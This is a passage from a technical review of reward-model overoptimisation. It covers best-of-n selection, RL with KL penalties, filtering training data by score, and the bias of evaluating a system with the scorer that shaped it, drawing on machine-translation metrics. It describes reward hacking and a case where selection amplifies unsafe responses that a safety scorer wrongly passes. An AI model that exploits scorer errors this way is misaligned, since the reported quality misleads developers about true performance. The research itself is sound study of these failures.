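The fitted curves show how far a developer can go past the peak before losing the whole gain in quality. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If quality peaks at n = 16, the gain is gone at 7.3 nats, or n of about 4,200. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL. However, without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so on these fits a run only 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose the whole gain. A developer could easily train for too long, but is unlikely to draw 4,200 samples per prompt by accident.

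A KL limit doesn't carry over between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score. A developer who saw best-of-n peak at 2 nats and stopped training there would probably stop too early. The two methods looked more alike at equal scores from the trained scorer. Even then, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and true quality and reached a higher peak in true quality.

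The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not improve true quality at a given KL, though the team warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Policy size had little effect on the KL at which quality peaked, although a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion.

The reinforcement learning curve also gives an estimate of how much retraining the scorer helps. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a fresh scorer for each, the predicted gain increases by β · d · log k. The team did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. The prediction fits Meta's practice of retraining its reward models before each round of Llama 2 training.

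### What later work confirmed and changed

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall, but the difference in shape between the two curves is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well.

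Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore supports only 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

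They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter reference scorer and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for taking the square root of log M is weak. The pattern was the same when they replaced best-of-n with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. However, they applied that formula to a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, all from the starting policy. The result is weak evidence about real training, which can produce responses outside that pool.

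*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n need not overoptimise. Its average quality depends on one curve, which plots true quality against the rank of the score. A larger n puts more weight on the highest ranks, and at n = 64 about half the weight is on the top 1%. Average quality can fall as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere.

When the score is true quality plus independent error, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur:

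- With normally distributed errors, a very high score is good evidence of high quality, so selection keeps helping.
- With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, the gain levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is almost always an error, and quality eventually returns to the policy's average.

It also matters whether the scorer's errors are independent of response quality. If the worst responses have the most variable errors, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. In one simulation where quality fell, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

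Gui and colleagues then examined 13 public reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved the coding benchmark MBPP+. One scorer's selections were best at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had dropped by 5.9 percentage points. Three others lowered that share at every n above 1. The remaining combinations may still fail at larger n, because 32 samples can't reveal an error that affects one response in a thousand.

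The highest-scoring wrong answer to a question is often one that the policy rarely gives. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this for most of the mathematics questions they examined, and they suggest that such answers are unlike the scorer's training data. On easy questions, best-of-32 did worse than taking the most common answer, but on hard questions it did better. Best-of-n can therefore also expose the scorer to unfamiliar text, because a larger n brings in responses that the policy seldom writes.

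### Limiting the pressure on the score

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure, HedgeTune, to find the n at which further selection stops improving true quality. It needs a sample of responses with both scores and measurements of true quality, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. The developer runs it once and uses the resulting n for all prompts.

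They also claim to prove that true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose that responses are good if they rank between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the score or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of returning a good one is 30% at n = 1, 33% at n = 2, 4% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, that true quality under best-of-n changes direction no more often than the curve of true quality against score rank does.

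A second option is to select less greedily. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a uniformly random choice. The probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. With λ = 1 and scores of 3, 2 and 1, the top response is picked 67% of the time. If the second score is 2.9 instead, the order is the same but that falls to 49%. HedgeTune converts scores to percentiles first, which removes this dependence.

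Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on small scorers, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and measured true quality with a larger reward model. The tuned methods avoided the decline in true quality that best-of-n showed when it overoptimised. When the scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was to apply no selection.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask when best-of-n is as good as any method could be. They assume that the scorer's squared error, averaged over the policy's own responses, is a small number ε². Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the policy, so the average squared error of the responses it returns is at most n · ε², and their average error is at most √(n · ε²). If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for n = 16. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the full range of quality,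 and so guarantees nothing. But a larger n also makes the samples more likely to include an excellent response, so the best n balances that benefit against the scorer's error.

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal when the ideal policy makes no response much more likely than the starting policy does. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. If 10% of a policy's answers are right, dropping all the wrong ones makes each right answer ten times as likely, and a moderate n is enough. When quality comes in many degrees, best-of-n can fall short of optimal at every n, with its loss shrinking only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks as fast as ε.

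InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, calculates a threshold for each prompt from a set of sampled scores. It is designed never to select a response below the threshold, and it accepts those above with a probability proportional to how far above they score. A separate constant limits how much more likely any response can become, so drawing more samples can't push quality below a guaranteed level. Adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores does no harm, because the threshold moves with them. But the method depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and the developer has to set the constant to suit the scorer's scale and the size of its errors.

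Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 samples each. With the smallest scorer, best-of-n reduced the policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest scorers, both methods raised accuracy by 12–13%. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the team tuned that method's constant but did not tune n. It still suggests that a remedy helps less when the scorer is better.

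Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against using squared error to judge a best-of-n scorer, because doubling every score changes the error but not which response is selected. They assume instead that the scorer seldom misranks two of the policy's own responses, and they judge success by win rate. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. That doesn't guarantee high average quality, since a few ranking errors could involve terrible responses. Quality can still fall when n is too large, and they propose a modified version of best-of-n that provably avoids this.

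Several other remedies need more than order within a prompt:

- Li and colleagues add up the scores of all responses that reach the same final answer, so that one high score can't easily carry a rare answer. Adding 1 to every score would add 5 to an answer with five supporters and only 1 to an answer with one, so an offset can change the winner. They normalise the scores first to deal with this. Their full method, which also samples in several rounds, reached 76% on a mathematics benchmark where best-of-n reached 61%.
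- *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses the score to steer each word as the policy writes. Strong steering raised the score, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated as wins or ties fell below 40%. A tight upper limit on each word's reward prevented this, but a fixed limit depends on the scorer's zero and scale.
- *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several scorers and tunes their weights, which reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images.

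Best-of-n selection can amplify the mistakes of a second scorer added as a safety check. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that discards responses the safety scorer rejects and returns the remaining response with the highest helpfulness score. The safety scorer passes some unsafe responses by mistake, and if these tend to score well on helpfulness, selection makes them more common in the output.

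Balashankar and colleagues train on their percentile-based calibrated score, which can't exceed 1, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the raw score beyond the starting model's best. They report that this reduces reward hacking. They also point out that ordinary training prepares a policy to give single responses, even if the developer will later use it with best-of-n. Adjusting the reward for best-of-n raised win rates under that selection by 3–8%.

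### Choosing n for each prompt

A fixed n wastes samples on easy prompts, where the first or second response may be good enough. Developers can save computation by stopping as soon as a good response appears, but then the score has to measure how good a response is, not just which of several is best.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a classic problem in which someone pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. If each new response costs c, the best rule is to stop once a score reaches the threshold τ at which

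average of max(score − τ, 0) = c

The left side is the expected improvement from one more response when the best score so far is τ. If the scores for a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c = 0.02, then τ is 0.8 and the rule stops after five responses on average.

Adding a prompt offset of 0.3 makes the scores run from 0.3 to 1.3, so a rule that still stops at 0.8 accepts any response in the top half, after two samples on average. With an offset of −0.3, no response can score above 0.7, so the rule keeps sampling until the budget runs out. Best-of-n would return the same response with either offset. The scale matters too, because doubling the scores doubles the apparent benefit of another sample but not the compute it requires. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* likewise presents the choice of n as a trade-off between expected reward and compute, which makes sense across prompts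 only if a point of reward is worth the same on each.

Kalayci and colleagues found that typical scores varied too much between prompts for a fixed threshold to be usable. They estimate the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores as sampling proceeds, then use the Bradley-Terry formula to compare each response's score with that estimate. This cancels the offset between prompts, but it relies on the gaps between scores and on an assumption about how the scores are distributed. On two datasets, the method matched the scores of fixed best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses, though true quality may still differ when scores match.

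Choosing n separately for each prompt is the hardest way to avoid overoptimisation. The developer would have to know at what n the scorer's errors start to outweigh the benefit of more samples on that prompt, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may be impossible. Gui and colleagues instead used responses with known correctness to set a limit on n for each combination of task, policy and scorer. Limits chosen on half of the data raised accuracy on the other half by 9 percentage points in the six combinations with bad top scores, and by less than 1 point on average over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations that needed a limit about as well as Gui and colleagues' own measure did.

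An absolute threshold can work with a suitable scorer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a system that returns the first answer whose verifier score passes a fixed threshold. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the system needed only about two answers per problem to beat a rule that waits for one answer to lead the vote, no matter how many answers that rule could draw. A percentile rule would accept an answer even if all the policy's answers to the prompt were bad.

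## What does filtering training data require of a score?

Best-of-n returns one response and discards the rest. A data filter also selects by score, but the policy then trains on the examples the filter keeps, so one bad choice can affect the answers to many later prompts. The discarded examples matter too, because the policy learns nothing from them.

### Wrongly kept and wrongly discarded examples

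How strict a filter should be depends partly on how many candidates are available. Suppose 30% of the candidates are good. A strict filter keeps 40% of the good examples and 5% of the bad ones, while a lenient filter keeps 90% of the good and 30% of the bad. From 100,000 candidates, the strict filter keeps 12,000 good examples and 3,500 bad ones, so 77% of what it keeps is good, compared with 56% for the lenient filter. A developer who needs about 10,000 examples should use the strict filter, since discarding 18,000 good examples wastes only the computing time used to generate them. From 2,000 candidates, the strict filter keeps only 240 good examples, while the lenient one keeps 540. Training on the larger set may well produce a better policy, despite its 420 bad examples.

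*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on rewards for coding agents, makes the same argument about rejection sampling. When candidates are plentiful, the scorer mainly has to avoid passing bad examples, but when they are scarce, it also has to avoid rejecting good ones.

The costliest error also depends on the kind of filter.

| Filter | What it compares | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|
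| Fixed cut-off | Each response with a set level | Scoring a whole group of prompts too high or too low |
| Top k per prompt | Responses to one prompt | Overrating a bad response |
| Highest and lowest scores as a pair | The two extremes for one prompt | Labelling the worse response "chosen" |
| Pairs with a large score gap | The gap between two responses | Giving a wide gap to a wrongly ordered pair |

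Top-k selection can keep wrong solutions even when the ranking is perfect. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight samples will be wrong in 66% of cases, and the filter will still keep one. A fixed score cut-off could reject all eight, but only if it is set at the right level for that problem.

### Picking, ranking and filtering with the same judges

The Qwen Team's June 2026 report compares these jobs most directly. The team tested four language-model judges on NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 tasks that each require writing a whole code repository. Several models wrote the programs, and the team kept up to four per task, chosen to differ in quality. Each judge turned the task's specification into a checklist, inspected and tested the program, and gave it an overall score. The team used the original repository's tests to measure true quality.

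In the table, "best pick" is the share of tasks on which the judge's top-scoring program also did best on the tests. Kendall's τ is the share of program pairs that the judge ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. The other rows give the average test score of all programs that the judge scored at or above a cut-off, with the number of programs in brackets.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
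|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pick | 70.4% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 54.5% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.493 | 0.420 |
| Cut-off 7 | 0.572 (198) | 0.550 (220) | 0.535 (225) | 0.548 (212) |
| Cut-off 8 | 0.615 (139) | 0.595 (129) | 0.610 (133) | 0.611 (118) |
| Cut-off 9 | 0.652 (81) | 0.683 (52) | 0.640 (65) | 0.671 (61) |
| Cut-off 10 | 0.721 (30) | 0.795 (19) | 0.753 (20) | 0.719 (18) |

Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at picking the best program and at ranking. Yet at a cut-off of 8, which the instructions define as a pass, the programs DeepSeek kept were slightly better (0.611 against 0.595). The Qwen Team conclude that a model that ranks programs well does not necessarily filter them well.

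These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. If the programs' test scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, each average is uncertain by nearly 0.03, and the gap is only 0.016. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because the two sets overlap. Qwen 3.7 Plus is ahead at each of the other three cut-offs. Its lead at picking the best program is also less secure than it looks, because its results varied by about 10 points between runs.

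The team also tried five versions of the instructions with a single judge, Qwen-Plus, and found a larger reversal. One version was best at both picking (67.4%) and ranking (0.473), and another was worst at both (57.9% and 0.379). At a cut-off of 9, the programs kept by the worst version averaged 0.725, against 0.624 for the best version. But those averages come from 30 and 22 programs, so this reversal could also easily be chance.

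The conclusion is still plausible. Picking the best program requires comparisons within a task, while a cut-off also compares programs from different tasks. A judge that gives higher scores on tasks that went well can pass a good set of programs even if it ranks the programs within each task poorly. Some of the mistakes the team observed would also harm filtering more than picking the best program. The judge sometimes approved code after only reading it, repaired bugs before testing, or excused failed tests. If such a mistake raises the scores of all four programs for a task equally, the best one still comes first, but all four may pass the cut-off.

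All four judges are prompted language models whose instructions define what a score of 8 means. A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no such definition, so a fixed cut-off would probably be less reliable for them.

### Filtered data against all the data

The Qwen Team then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on solutions written by a stronger in-house model. Simple rules removed broken attempts and left 19,050 solutions. The in-house model then judged its own work, and just over 9,000 solutions scored 8 or more. On a coding test where the untrained model scored 11.41, the final results were:

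- 23.52 with the filtered data;
- 21.61 with a random sample of the same size;
- 24.75 with all the data, after about 40% more training steps.

The filter therefore chose better examples than chance, but the discarded examples were still useful. The 1.91-point gain over random selection is not much larger than the noise. With all the data, the score fell from 23.14 after 300 steps to 21.15 after 450, then rose to 24.75 after 600. After 150 steps, the filtered data gave the lowest score of the three. The experiment used only one judge, which was not among the four in the table, so the results can't show whether a better ranker or a better filter produces a better policy.

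In another case, training on the highest-scoring half of the data worked better than training on all of it. *ToolRM (2025)* describes a reward model for language models that call software tools. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 62.5% accuracy when trained on the 8,000 highest-scoring examples, compared with 58.4% when trained on a random 8,000 and 61.0% when trained on all 16,000. *Atla Selene Mini (2025)*, which presents a language model for evaluation, compares filtered and random subsets of equal size for several datasets. Filtering helped much more with some datasets than with others, so the developers chose which ones to filter.

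Comparing the filtered set with a random sample of equal size shows whether the score carries useful information. Developers also need to compare the filtered set with the full one, because filtering with a good score can still discard too much data.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a much clearer difference between best-of-n and filtering. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on the same HelpSteer2 response pairs, five with the Bradley-Terry loss and five to predict each response's human rating. They then tested both kinds on HelpSteer, which has four responses per prompt and ratings from 0 to 4.

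In best-of-4, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The responses picked by the models trained on ratings were 0.016 points better on average, well within the margin of error. When each model kept the top 30% of all responses, the difference grew to 0.180 points. The responses kept by the models trained on ratings had an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the other kind and 2.83 for random selection, so training on ratings nearly doubled the benefit of the filter. A developer who compared the models only by best-of-4 would have missed this difference.

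A second experiment suggests the cause. The error in predicting ratings has two parts, the error in the gaps between responses to the same prompt and the error in the prompt's average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models on both parts and others on the gaps alone. The models trained on gaps alone ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they kept had a lower average rating (3.23 against 3.35). The same happened with a smaller model, and in every pair of runs at both sizes.

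They also calculated how much six public reward models could improve as filters. Keeping each model's own ranking within prompts but taking the ideal number of responses from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the ranking within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. The first figure is probably too high, because only one person rated each response and the ideal allocation benefits from ratings that are high by chance. Even so, most of the possible improvement was in comparisons between prompts.

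Selecting within each prompt avoids comparing scores across prompts, but it can keep lower-rated responses. On half of the HelpSteer prompts, the reward model ArmoRM's top choices for each prompt had an average rating of 3.24. Its top 30% of the whole pool averaged 3.40, even though this kept slightly more data. Some prompts had better responses than others, and pooling could take several responses from those prompts and none from the rest.

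Pooled filters therefore favour prompts the policy already answers well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's estimated average from the scores, between 28 and 91 of the 454 selections moved to the third of prompts with the worst responses. The average rating fell, as section two described, but a developer who wants the policy to improve on difficult prompts might accept that loss, because a filter that maximises average quality supplies few examples of those prompts.

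Pooled filters can also favour some prompts for no good reason. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 scorers tested gave lower scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings were nearly the same for both halves. If scores were normally distributed with the largest of these differences, a filter that kept 30% of responses overall would keep about 37% of responses to short prompts and 23% of responses to long ones. Differences between topics were smaller, under 0.15 standard deviations in two ways of dividing the prompts.

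A misplaced cut-off can still leave mostly acceptable data. When the researchers applied cut-offs from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, most kept far more responses than planned, but the extra ones were mostly acceptable. Across the six reward models, 3.4–8.5% of the kept responses were rated below 2, compared with 0.4–3.1% in the data used to set the cut-offs.

Whether better selection produces a better policy remains unclear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one pool twice, once by raw score and once by score minus the prompt average, then trained a policy on each set with DPO. The two sets shared less than half their examples, but neither policy was better. Both won only about 50% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training may have been too weak to reveal any difference.

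### Labelling pairs for DPO

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more responses per prompt can make training worse when a developer labels the highest-scoring response "chosen" and the lowest "rejected", even though more samples should give a clearer contrast. They used ArmoRM to score between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO. As the number of samples grew, results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, fluctuated or fell.

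To find out why, they took seven responses from each prompt's 200: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below average rather than the lowest-scoring one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with the response two standard deviations above average gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual method.

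Pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 200 responses had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policies, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. The lowest-scoring response is probably bad in an obvious way, so the policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about what makes a good answer better than an average one.

They recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of a random five. This filter needs only the order of the responses, whereas finding a response two standard deviations below the mean also depends on the spacing of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding the extreme may matter more than hitting an exact position.

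A reward model can also check labels from another source. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare responses to Chinese prompts. Some of its judgments were circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. They trained a reward model on a smaller set of human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's judgments until the order was consistent.

Such a check can't remove an error that the reward model shares with the original judge. A preference for long answers is a likely example, so Wen and colleagues also balanced the number of pairs won by the longer response with the number won by the shorter one. In the GPT-4o part of their dataset, chosen responses average 458 characters and rejected ones 394. In the human part, the averages are 440 and 433.

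### A scorer that helped best-of-n but not pair selection

*Med-REFL* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the same reward models succeeded at one job and failed at the other. The method uses DPO to teach language models to correct their own mistakes on medical exam questions. A model first writes a tree of possible reasoning steps for each question. A step's value is the share of paths through it that reach the right answer minus the share that reach a wrong one, so a step with three successful paths out of four has a value of 0.5. The method uses these values to label reasoning "chosen" or "rejected".

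Yang and colleagues then trained reward models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to predict the quality of reasoning from these trees. The reward models improved accuracy when used to help choose among several answers to a test question, but no policy trained on the DPO pairs they selected beat the baseline. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tree values already provide the best signal for training.

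A likely explanation is that the tree values depend on the known answers to the training questions, while the reward models only imitate those values and so are unlikely to select better pairs. At test time the answers are unknown, so even an imperfect estimate is useful. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model may add nothing when a developer has better information, but it doesn't show that reward models are generally unable to select pairs.

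Their other results fit this explanation. Training on pairs that a 3-billion-parameter reward model had selected from ordinary random solutions raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.9% to 62.2%. The full method reached 65.7%, but it also used more than twice as many pairs and included examples of self-correction. A closer comparison used either GPT-4.1 or the tree values to choose among the same reasoning steps. Accuracy was 60.6% with GPT-4.1, which had to judge the steps without knowing the right answers, and 61.9% with the tree values.

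### Keeping only pairs with a wide gap

Pairs of responses with similar scores are often mislabelled, so many developers discard them. *RS-DPO (2024)* describes an early version of this filter, which samples several responses to each prompt and keeps pairs whose score gap exceeds a threshold. It also notes that better reward models typically spread their scores more widely. When they do, the same threshold keeps more pairs from the same responses, so developers have to set it again whenever they change the reward model.

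*COIG-P (2025)*, which presents a Chinese preference dataset, reports that a trained policy improved as the minimum gap rose to 2.0 and got worse beyond that. The experiment started from only 1,000 prompts, and a larger minimum gap leaves fewer pairs, so the decline may reflect a lack of data.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided a public dataset into three groups by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two responses. To control for the amount of data, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Wider gaps produced better policies. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern. When the two responses scored one and two standard deviations above average, the win rate was 34.63%, compared with 48.18% for their best pairing.

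One reason is that when two responses are similar, DPO can make both less likely, including the better one. Pang and colleagues avoid this by training on wide-gap pairs with DPO, then training the model to imitate only the chosen response from each close pair. This worked better than discarding the close pairs. A pair with an unreliable label can still contain two good responses, and imitation doesn't require knowing which is better.

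*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap (2025)* recommends the opposite rule, keeping pairs with a small gap. But it measures the gap with the DPO model's implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely a response is under that model than under the reference model. A small gap means that the model hardly separates the two responses yet. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, these pairs get more weight in the gradient than pairs with a wide gap, so the model learns more from them.

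The two rules can both be right because they measure different things. A wide gap between an outside scorer's ratings suggests that the label is reliable, and a small implicit gap suggests that the policy can still learn from the pair, so the best pairs may have both.

A wide gap doesn't guarantee that either response is good. Scores of 1 and −4 have a gap of 5, while scores of 6 and 4 have a gap of 2, so a filter with a minimum gap of 3 would keep the first pair and drop the second. *What Matters in Data for DPO? (2025)* argues that losing pairs like the second is serious, because DPO has no direct way to make excellent responses more likely if the training pairs don't contain any. Developers who filter by gap therefore also need to check the quality of the chosen responses, so they again face the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

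### Loss of diversity

A filter can raise average quality while removing most examples of a particular skill. *AlpaGasus (2023)* applies one cut-off to 52,002 training examples and keeps 9,229. The resulting model matched or beat one trained on all the data in 22 of 29 skills, but not in coding. The filter had removed 88.2% of the 718 coding examples, leaving 85, compared with 82.3% of all examples.

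*Safactory (2026)* compares nine scorers on the same 52,002 examples, using each to select 9,000 for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. One scorer gave higher scores to long, well-formatted responses. Another gave higher scores to long, natural conversations, and its selection left out most of the short mathematics examples. The model trained on that selection scored 14.5 overall, below the 18.1 from training on everything. Training on less data may account for some of the loss, but selections of the same size from scorers that favoured other kinds of examples improved different skills.

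The problem also occurs with scores that don't come from reward models. *Predictive Data Selection (2025)* examines a method that selects web pages for pretraining by scoring whole websites. The method raised the *Guardian* website's share of the text from 0.12% to 1.12% and could drop Wikipedia entirely. On two benchmarks, the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly selected pages.

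Adding random examples is a simple but unreliable remedy. *Train on Validation (ToV) (2025)* scores training examples by how much they should help on a target task. In five instruction-tuning experiments, a set of half top-scoring and half random examples did better than an equally large set of only top-scoring examples in three and worse in two.

Developers can also filter each kind of task separately. *LASER (2025)* uses a process reward model to score mathematics examples and a different scorer for code, on the grounds that one standard doesn't suit every kind of problem. Scores then need to be comparable only within a category. Developers still have to decide how many examples to take from each category, because scores from different scorers have no common scale.

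## Can the score that shaped a system also measure it?

Developers who have used a reward model to train a policy, pick its responses or filter its data often use the same reward model to report how much the system has improved. The reported gain is usually too large, because training, selection and filtering all push the system towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates.

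### Measured gain and true gain

In the earlier example, a score was true quality plus an independent error, each normally distributed with variance 1, and best-of-16 raised the score by 2.50 but true quality by only 1.25. The score in this simple model has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.414. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the first figure:

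1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50

Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the rise, and a developer who reports the score doubles the real gain.

Switching to another scorer may not solve this. Take a second scorer that adds its own error to the same true quality, and suppose its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first scorer's. Selection raised the first scorer's error by 1.25, so it raises the second scorer's error by half as much, 0.62. The second scorer reports 1.25 + 0.62, or 1.87. In general, if the correlation is ρ and the errors are equally large, the second scorer reports

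(1 + ρ) × true gain

This is correct only when ρ is zero.

The bias can change which system looks best. Suppose a rival system's responses are truly better than the original policy's by 1.5. If the rival uses no selection, its gain will be about 1.5 on every scorer, because its responses were not picked for being overrated. The best-of-16 system has a smaller true gain of 1.25, but it still ranks above the rival on the first scorer (2.50) and the second (1.87). Only a scorer with unrelated errors would rank the two correctly.

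More test prompts reduce the random variation in an average score but not its bias. Fresh prompts can show whether a policy has memorised its training prompts, but they don't remove this bias because the scorer makes the same kinds of error on them. Averaging over ten scorers would still give 1.87 if each scorer's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the scorer used for selection.

### How translation systems use learned metrics

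Machine translation provides unusually good evidence on this problem because its researchers use the same learned metrics to select translations, train systems and evaluate them, and regularly compare the results with human ratings.

A learned translation metric is a reward model. It is a network trained to imitate human ratings, and it scores a translation given the source text. COMET and MetricX are two widely used families. A *reference-based* metric also takes a human translation as input, while a *quality-estimation* metric does not. Older *lexical* metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, have no learned component and count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

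There are two common ways to select a translation with a metric. *Quality-estimation reranking* is ordinary best-of-n with a quality-estimation metric. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* uses a reference-based metric, although no human translation is available when the system is in use. The system samples n translations and treats each of them as a stand-in reference. It then returns the translation with the highest average score against all of them:

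average score of translation i = (1/n) · Σ_j u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where u is the metric, yᵢ the translation being scored and yⱼ the stand-in reference.

Suppose a system samples translations A, B and C. The metric gives 0.9 for A against B, 0.6 for A against C and 0.4 for B against C, whichever of the two serves as the reference. Excluding self-comparisons, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.50 for C, so the system returns A. MBR decoding therefore favours translations that resemble the others. It also takes more computation than reranking, since 128 samples require 16,384 comparisons instead of 128 scores.

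### Higher scores without better translations

Researchers had sometimes assumed that they could fairly evaluate a system that selects translations with one metric by scoring it with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and selected among them with each of 17 metrics, a few of which covered only African or Indian languages. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next word and uses no metric.

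The table shows some of the average scores. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others.

| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 |

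Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had selected. The learned metrics also gave good scores to each other's selections. For example, selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 4.3 points, more than half of the 7.6 points gained by selecting with XCOMET-XXL itself. Every learned metric's selections scored worse than greedy decoding on chrF.

These scores alone can't show whether the translations improved. Kovacs and colleagues therefore had human raters mark errors in translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. Each translation received 0 to 25 error points, with more points for more serious errors, and the same rater assessed all translations of a given segment.

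Selecting with a single metric did not generally produce better translations than greedy decoding. In four cases, the selected translations were significantly worse, although they scored significantly better on other learned metrics. The next table gives the average error points for two of the six language pairs, with an ensemble of several metrics in the last column.

| | Greedy | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | Ensemble |
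|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English–German, reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English–German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
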